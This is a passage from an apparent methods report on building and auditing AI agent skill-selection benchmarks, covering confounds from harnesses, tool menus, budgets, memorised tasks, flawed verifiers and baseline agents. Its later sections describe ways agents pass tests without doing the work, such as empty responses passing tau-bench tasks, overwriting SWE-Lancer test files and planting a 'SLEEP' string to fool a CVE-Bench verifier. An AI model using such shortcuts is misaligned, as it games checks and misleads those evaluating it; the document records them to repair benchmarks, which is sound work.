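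Luck can add to the contrast, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. If every result were a coin flip and the skills did nothing, about 28% of pairs would still meet the main condition with two frontier and three weak models, as in the study. On those pairs, the frontier models would appear to gain 61 points and the weak ones to lose 7. Real results are less random than that, so luck probably explains much less of the actual contrast, but finding out how much would require new runs of all seven models.

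The paper includes a partial rerun. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, first scored 2.9% with the original skills, 8.8 points below its score without them. When the researchers ran the same skills again as a baseline for another experiment, it scored 10.4%, so most of the apparent harm disappeared. This could happen if the filter had favoured pairs on which Gemma was unlucky, but a change in how the model was hosted could also explain it. The other two weak models scored about the same both times.

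Some of the difficulty that weak models have with skills is probably real. Kimi-K3, a stronger model that had not seen any of the weak models' attempts, rewrote the skills to be easier to follow. All three weak models then scored between 6 and 9 points above the later baseline.

Other studies find the opposite pattern. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, skills helped smaller models more than larger ones from the same company, such as GPT-5.4 nano compared with GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues took 334 of their 607 tasks from this evaluation, so the tasks alone can't explain the disagreement, but the choice of models might. Claude Haiku, one of the smaller models in the *Framework* study, may be strong enough to follow most skills and still have a lot to gain from them, whereas Gemma-4-E4B often can't finish the task.

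*Dynamic Agent Skills* lists several more papers in which weaker models gained more in relative terms, and cautions that they used different harnesses and definitions of gain. The definition alone can reverse the order. These are two results from SkillBench-Venus-E:

| Model | No skill | Right skill supplied | Gain in points | Gain relative to the no-skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6% | 22.9% | 21.3 | 1,333% |
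| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.9% | 72.7% | 43.7 | 151% |

The weaker model has almost nine times the relative gain but only half the gain in points.

The scoring rule also affects the comparison. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), skills raised every model's score by 5.1% to 7.4% when models got credit for partly finished work. When models had to meet every requirement, the stronger ones gained more than the weaker ones. A weak model may follow enough of a skill to earn more partial credit without meeting every requirement.

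A benchmark can therefore test selection well in one model and be nearly useless for another. If a frontier model loses 29.2 points when it misses the right skill, choosing correctly 90% of the time instead of 50% adds about 12 points to its score. For a weaker model that loses only 1.2 points, the same improvement adds about half a point, so a flat score is not evidence that its choices stayed the same. Authors should report the skill gain for each model they test and, for models that gain little, use the run record to compare their choices.

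### Ceilings and floors

The gain also changes as models improve. At the ceiling, a model passes nearly every attempt without the skill, so the skill can add almost nothing. At the floor, the model fails nearly every attempt even with the skill. The next table gives an example of each for the same two agents, which choose correctly 90% and 50% of the time. A wrong choice is assumed to be as bad as having no skill.

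| | No skill | Right skill | Difference between the agents | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 95% | 98% | 1.2 points | about 3,100 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 20 points | about 85 |
| Floor | 1% | 4% | 1.2 points | about 3,300 |

The gain is 3 points at both the ceiling and the floor, so a reader who sees only the gain can't tell which case applies. A task at the ceiling needs a requirement the model can't meet unaided, while a task at the floor may need a clearer skill or less work after the agent chooses a skill.

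An average can hide tasks that models already do so well without skills that skills can add little. *SKILLS* (2026) tested models on the operations of telephone networks. GLM-5 Turbo had the highest score without skills, 73.0%, and gained only 5.4 points from them. But on the complex scenarios, skills added 33 points however strong the model was. Removing the easy scenarios would have made the benchmark more sensitive to the choice of skill without any new tasks.

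In one subject, GLM-5 scored 100% without the skill and 75% with it. The researchers think the guidance distracted a model that could already do the tasks. But a score of 100% can only stay the same or fall, so a few unlucky runs would also look like harm from the skill.

Strict marking can hide a skill's effect by failing every run. *Beyond Gain* tested 59 skills from SkillsBench with newly written tasks. For 28 of them, no run met every requirement, with or without the skill, so the gain was zero under pass-or-fail marking. Yet models without the skill met 56% of the relevant requirements on average, and the skill raised that share. Partial credit would show the difference on such tasks, but it would also count unfinished reports as partly successful.

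### When models no longer need a skill

Anthropic advises skill writers to rerun their tests whenever the model changes, since the new model may already use the skill's techniques by default. Anthropic's testing tool also records running time and token use, which are worth checking because a skill might still save time on tasks the model can do alone.

The results should be compared task by task, because a higher average does not guarantee that every skill has become less necessary. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) cites an earlier finding by the same authors that even when an upgraded model scored higher overall, its success on some items reliably fell.

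*Beyond Gain* examines when a library should stop offering a skill to a given model. Some published rules retire a skill when its gain is close to zero, whether the model already succeeds without it (the ceiling) or fails even with it (the floor). The paper proposes retiring a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it, and tests both rules on 844 skills with one model, Qwen3.6-27B. The first rule in the table retires a skill whose gain or loss is less than 10 points.

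| How the model did | Skills | Retired for near-zero gain | Retired for a high score without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well with and without the skill | 271 | 166 | 209 |
| Well only with the skill | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Badly with and without the skill | 73 | 42 | 0 |
| Anything else | 302 | 27 | 14 |

The third row is the main argument against the near-zero rule, which would retire 42 skills as if the model had learned them, when the model can't do the work at all. The zero in the last column is guaranteed by definition, because a model that does badly without a skill can't score 80% without it. For a fairer test, the researchers applied each rule to one task and judged the model on a second task for the same skill. The near-zero rule then wrongly retired 45% of the skills that the model couldn't do with or without help, while the new rule wrongly retired 14%. These percentages come from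 only 29 decisions, but chance wouldn't easily explain a difference this large.

A high score without the skill can also mean that the task didn't require the skill, as with the flat sales data. The researchers accept a high score only if at least one other model gains more than 10 points from the skill on the same task. Only 53% of the tasks with high scores met this condition. No model would gain on the flat data, so the rule would be inconclusive there.

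The verdict on a skill also depends on the model. Across four models, 37% of the skills got contradictory verdicts, and differences between runs explained only a small part of the disagreement. A firm that switches to another model, even a stronger one, should repeat the test before deleting any skills.

There is still little evidence on whether retiring skills lowers scores. Deleting the 18 SkillsBench skills that the researchers' rule selected hardly changed the average score, but the deletions affected only 17 of 81 tasks. The result is compatible with a loss of up to about 11 points on each of those tasks. Deleting skills by the near-zero rule didn't clearly lower scores either, so the experiment can't establish which rule is safer.

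### When to replace a task

A benchmark's author may have reason to drop a task even when the library's owner has reason to keep the skill it was meant to test. Once agents can complete the task without the skill, the task is useless for testing selection, even if the skill is still valuable for other work.

Each time a stronger model appears, the author should run it on every task with and without the right skill. *Beyond Gain* has a procedure for skill libraries that adapts well to the results:

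- If the model scores at least 80% without the skill and no other model gains from it, the task probably doesn't test the skill. The author should write a new one. If the second attempt fails in the same way, the procedure gives no verdict on the skill, and a benchmark author could drop it.
- If the score without the skill is within 20 points of the threshold, two more tasks for the same skill will help more than further runs of the first.
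- If the model scores below 40% both with and without the skill, the skill may need repair. The author should also check the verifier and the difficulty of the work before discarding the task.

A task on which the newest model scores at the ceiling may still discriminate among weaker models. A benchmark author can keep it in a separate set for comparing small models and leave it out when comparing the strongest ones.

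Replacing tasks makes old and new scores hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder. Running several of the same agents on both versions of the benchmark shows how much of the change comes from the tasks. The new tasks also need the full set of checks, including fresh runs after any filtering, because replacing only the tasks with small gains is again selecting on noisy results.

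## Ruling out other causes of a score

A difference between two scores can be large and repeatable and still have nothing to do with which skill the agents chose. In the formula pass rate = p_wrong + s × (p_right − p_wrong), only s describes selection. A confound changes p_right or p_wrong but not s. For example, a slow server that ends runs early lowers both rates without affecting how well the agent chooses skills.

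A general check based on the formula is to tell the agent which skill to use, so that its choice can't vary, and then change the suspected cause. If the score changes, something other than selection caused the change.

### The harness

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, with the same starting files, limits and verifiers. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

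The rankings changed too. Kimi-K3 trailed GLM-5.3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but led it by 3.4 in Nanobot. Each model attempted each task only once per harness, so the 3.4-point lead may be luck, but the 12-point swing is harder to attribute to luck.

Other studies report smaller effects, including *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests agents on business operations, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which compares harnesses for programming. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, no harness moved the average score by more than 0.7 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

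| Study | Gap between harnesses for the same model |
|---|---|
| *InfoOrgBench* | up to 5.3 points |
| Vats and Golev | 0 to 8 points |
| *OfficePrism* | 3.5 to 15.4 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 39.2 points |

Some of each gap is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on 15 customer-service tasks, changing only the agent's strategy setting moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks, but an identical rerun of Claude Sonnet moved its score by two. An author should therefore repeat the runs in one harness before attributing a difference to a change of harness.

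Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far harnesses disturb rankings. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. On nine benchmarks, the reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. In simplified notation, their formula for models is

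reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T and H measure how much the models' relative standing depends on the task and on the harness, and E is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but does not change H/h. If M and H are both 1, a benchmark with two harnesses can't exceed a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With eight harnesses the limit is 0.89.

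Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses and none had more than three.

In a skill benchmark, the harness can also change which skill the agent selects. In Han and colleagues' experiments, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. Telling the agent which skill to use separates the harness's effect on selection from its effect on how hard the work is. Suppose an agent passes 55% of tasks in one harness and 70% in another when it chooses for itself. If it passes 80% in both when told the right skill, the harness changed how well it chose. If it passes 75% and 90% when told, the second harness probably just makes the work easier.

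### The menu of tools and skills

ToolBench offers agents more than 16,000 callable services, too many to show at once, so a search program first picks a short menu. *The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the menu. The agent, Qwen2.5-72B, saw 32 tools and could make up to eight calls on each of 304 tasks.

They argue that menus based on relevance leave out necessary tools. For a request to email a receipt, a search easily finds the tool that sends it. But that tool needs the receipt and the customer's address, which come from tools that share few words with the request. Their method learns from successful runs which tools produce the inputs that others need, and lists those tools on the menu before the ones that depend on them.

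| Menu of 32 tools | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| ToolBench's own | 73.7% |
| The same tools in a better order | 77.3% |
| Prerequisite tools included and listed in order | 89.8% |

The last menu raised the number of passes from 224 to 273: 50 more tasks passed, and one that had passed before failed. For 27 of the 50, the original menu had lacked part of the required chain of tools, so those failures are poor evidence that the agent chose badly. The gain from reordering alone is weaker evidence because it is only about 11 tasks in a single set of runs, though its direction is plausible.

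The better menu also helped some agents more than others, adding 16.1, 12.8 and 6.9 points with three different models. Switching menus can therefore change the gap between two models by about 9 points.

Babu and Iyer (2026) found an even larger effect on synthetic office tasks in *ToolMenuBench*. Across seven models, success rose from 32.1% when agents were shown every tool to 85.7% when a filter showed only the tools needed for the next step. The filter had already made most of the choice, so the higher score is evidence that the filter works, not that the agent chooses well. The benchmark separately records whether the right tool was visible, whether the agent selected it and whether the task succeeded.

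An author can detect an impossible menu without running a model. For *4 tools, no CSV*, Nakamura (2026) wrote a small program that starts with the information in the request, runs every tool whose inputs are available, adds the outputs and repeats until nothing new appears. If the program never reaches the requested result, the menu lacks a needed tool. The check assumes that each tool's stated inputs and outputs are accurate.

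The order and wording of the skill list need a different check. If a harness lists skills alphabetically and the right one often comes first, an agent that always opens the first skill will appear to choose well. The benchmark's author should shuffle the list between runs and give every agent the same set of orders. To check wording, two people can independently write descriptions of the same skills. If agent A beats agent B with one set of descriptions and loses with the other, the result depends on the wording.

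### Time and token budgets

An agent can choose the right skill and still run out of time while following it. Vats and Golev found that one harness tended to fail by reaching its turn limit and another by idling until time ran out, regardless of the model. Tokens used per solved task also differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, so a tighter token limit could have produced a much larger gap in pass rates.

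In the ToolBench experiment, invalid calls counted toward the eight-call limit just as valid ones did, so a better tool menu may have helped partly because agents wasted fewer calls. Running the same comparison with a 16-call limit would test this.

More spending doesn't guarantee a better result. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but fully completed fewer tasks.

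The author should record why each run ended and rerun any that hit a limit with that limit doubled. If many of them then pass, the original score partly measured speed. A firm may care about speed, but it should know that the score includes it.

### Memorised tasks

A model that saw a task during training may pass it without opening any skill, which raises p_wrong and makes good selection look less valuable. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems published later.

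Roig prevents agents from scoring with remembered answers by generating new values and files for every test. The benchmark has 19 question templates, each with 30 random versions.

Fresh data may not be enough on a skill benchmark, because the model can also memorise the skill. If a model remembers that the firm's year starts in February, it will pass with any sales figures. The author has to change the rule too, for example by moving the start of the year to November in both the skill and the verifier. If agents without the skill pass the public version far more often than the altered one, they probably remembered the rule.

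### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned many of these precautions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks and published reports of faults, and organised the checklist around two conditions.

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test.
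- **Outcome validity:** a positive verdict means that the agent really did solve the task.

The sales task lacks task validity if last year's report is in the same folder and shows the quarters. It lacks outcome validity if the verifier checks only that a report exists. The last part of the checklist covers reporting, including statistical tests and comparisons with simple baselines.

They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The faults moved scores in both directions:

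| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, computer use | Websites had changed since the authors wrote the tests | 28 points too low for one agent on the browser tasks |

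Their repair of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, illustrates both conditions. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The verifier searched the database's log for that word, so an agent could pass by including the command where it never ran. This outcome fault inflated performance by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but agents could reach the server directly. The researchers found this task fault because agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs. Closing the shortcut lowered the success rate by 10 points.

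Other researchers now use the checklist to report on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through it part by part and names the lack of a human baseline as its own main gap.

### Passing by doing nothing

The best-known fault that Zhu, Jin and colleagues found is in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers by talking to them and changing a database. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the verifier passes the agent if the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%.

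Some other τ-bench tasks only require the agent's reply to contain certain text from the database. An agent that prints the entire database passes those as well, which brings its airline score to about 40%.

Several groups have since repaired the benchmark. For *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks, dropping those with wrong answers, contradictory rules, vague requests or dates already in the past. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, corrected wrong expected actions and tightened the marking in *𝜏³-Bench*, using many fixes from outside audits. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, shows why such repairs matter for comparisons. Strong models scored substantially higher on the repaired tasks because impossible tasks had capped their scores. The original scoring had also inflated some models' results.

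*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor. An agent that did nothing still got full marks on 23 of the airline tasks. The audit included banking tasks, which Sierra introduced with τ³-bench, so the faulty airline tasks were probably still there after that release's fixes.

Skill benchmarks can have the same fault if they include tasks where the right choice is to open no skill. An agent that does nothing would get full credit for its choice on these tasks. Each such task should therefore require some finished work, or a refusal that gives the correct reason.

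### Testing the verifier with known answers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested verifiers by giving them work whose quality they already knew. Their method suits the sales task well:

- The reference report, with quarters starting in February, must pass.
- The untouched folder must fail.
- A report with quarters starting in April, as in the tax skill, must fail.
- A correct report with an extra column of notes must pass, if the request allows one.

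The third item is a near-miss, a wrong answer that falls just short of a right one. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On these tasks, it rejected an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. For a skill benchmark, the most useful near-miss is the result of following the distractor an agent is most likely to choose.

The audit found similar faults elsewhere. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, checked a data transfer by comparing five overall counts, so it gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer". On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks even when a piece of the reference solution was missing.

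Language models are inconsistent judges. The model that judges MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it was given the same input twice. Judges can also differ greatly from one another. Yan and colleagues had three models score the same 50 runs that used their menu. Two passed 70% and 72% of the runs, but GPT-5.5 passed only 34%. The menu still ranked first under all three judges, though under GPT-5.5 its lead over the best rival shrank from 16 points to 4, or two tasks.

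A benchmark's tools also need checking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in a medical benchmark that reports success without saving anything, and a car-rental tool that ignores the rental's end date. An agent can't tell from such a tool's reply that anything went wrong. Calling each tool once and inspecting the result exposes this kind of fault.

Repairing a task can change what it measures. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench revised 28 tasks, 16 of them because the instructions and the tests disagreed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) explains that the maintainers usually changed the test to accept any correct solution, because adding the test's expectation to the instructions would give the agent part of the answer. On a skill benchmark, such an addition could remove the need for the skill.

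### Abilities the benchmark did not mean to test

An agent may choose the right skill, follow it, and still fail because it can't produce the required file format. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks, treats this as one of the main threats to a benchmark's validity.

The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445. One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each article, and a second sorted the answers into categories. The main counts include the following:

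| Feature of the benchmark | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Requires a specific output format | 21.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Some of these figures depend on judgement. When the researchers had 46 articles reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Many of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers, so the shares may differ for agent benchmarks.

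Of the review's eight recommendations, the most relevant here is to measure the intended ability "and only" that ability. The reviewers suggest testing the other abilities a task requires separately and allowing retries when an answer has the wrong format. Before running the sales task, an author could give the agent the quarterly calendar in the request and check that it can add the figures and save the report. If the agent fails this check, its score on the full task isn't useful evidence of how well it selects tools.

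### Baseline agents to run first

An author can find many of these faults by running four simple agents before paying for a full evaluation. The first does nothing, so it needs no model, and the author only has to run the verifier on the starting files. The other three use an ordinary model told to open a random skill, every skill or the right one.

Suppose the library holds 20 skills, and each task has one right skill. Agents pass 80% of attempts with the right skill and 10% with a wrong skill or none. An agent that picks a skill at random gets the right one in 1 of 20 attempts on average, so it passes 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13.5%.

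| Baseline agent | Expected pass rate | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | If higher, the verifier accepts unfinished work |
| Opens one skill at random | 13.5% | If much higher, distractors also work or the task needs no skill |
| Opens every skill | up to about 80% | If much lower, extra skills mislead the agent or use up its budget |
| Opens the right skill, as told | 80% | If much lower, the work is too hard, the skill is poor or the verifier is too strict |

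A sound benchmark leaves a wide gap between the random agent and the agent told the right skill. Here the gap is 66.5 points, which is the range in which better selection can raise the score. An agent that chooses for itself should usually score within that range. If it scores above the told agent, it may have found a shortcut or a better skill than the author's, so its run records are worth checking.

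An agent that opens every skill is the hardest to rule out. If it passes 80% of the time, the pass rate can't distinguish it from a perfect selector. Telling them apart then requires measuring precision, which is 5% for this agent, or counting the tokens it used. Adding distractors that contradict the right skill may also lower its score.

The agent that is told which skill to use should still have the full library installed. Comparing it with an agent that has only the right skill shows how much the other skills interfere. If the pass rate is 72% with the full library and 80% with only the right skill, the other skills account for 8 percentage points that an author might otherwise attribute to bad choices.

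None of the four baselines detects a memorised rule or a harness that favours one model. They need only one model and a few runs per task to find the large faults.

### When the variation is part of the job

A critic could reply that firms use different harnesses, word their skills differently and set different budgets. A benchmark that fixes every condition gives a clean comparison, but the result may hold only for one harness, one menu of skills and one time limit.

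The reply doesn't justify faulty verifiers or tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because no firm wants to pay for an empty report. Authors should repair those. Scores on memorised public tasks are also a poor guide to how an agent will do on a firm's private work.

Hardy and colleagues argue that the same variation can be signal or noise depending on the claim, and this applies to harnesses, menus and budgets. A harness that suits the model is a real advantage for a firm choosing a complete system and should count, but it is a source of error for a researcher who wants to know which model selects skills best. *OfficePrism* therefore reports each combination of model, harness and tool package separately.

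The better answer to the critic is to vary the conditions on purpose. If every model runs in the same three harnesses with the same shuffled menus, the author can average over these conditions and report how much the ranking changed between them. Giving each model a different harness would make it impossible to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

This design costs more per task, so an author with a fixed budget must use fewer tasks. That can be worthwhile when the ranking depends heavily on the harness. When the harness hardly matters, as on InfoOrgBench, the money is better spent on more tasks. A small pilot with two or three harnesses can help the author decide.

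A firm that has already chosen its harness and budget can keep both fixed. It should still vary the wording of requests and the order of the skills, since both will change in daily use.
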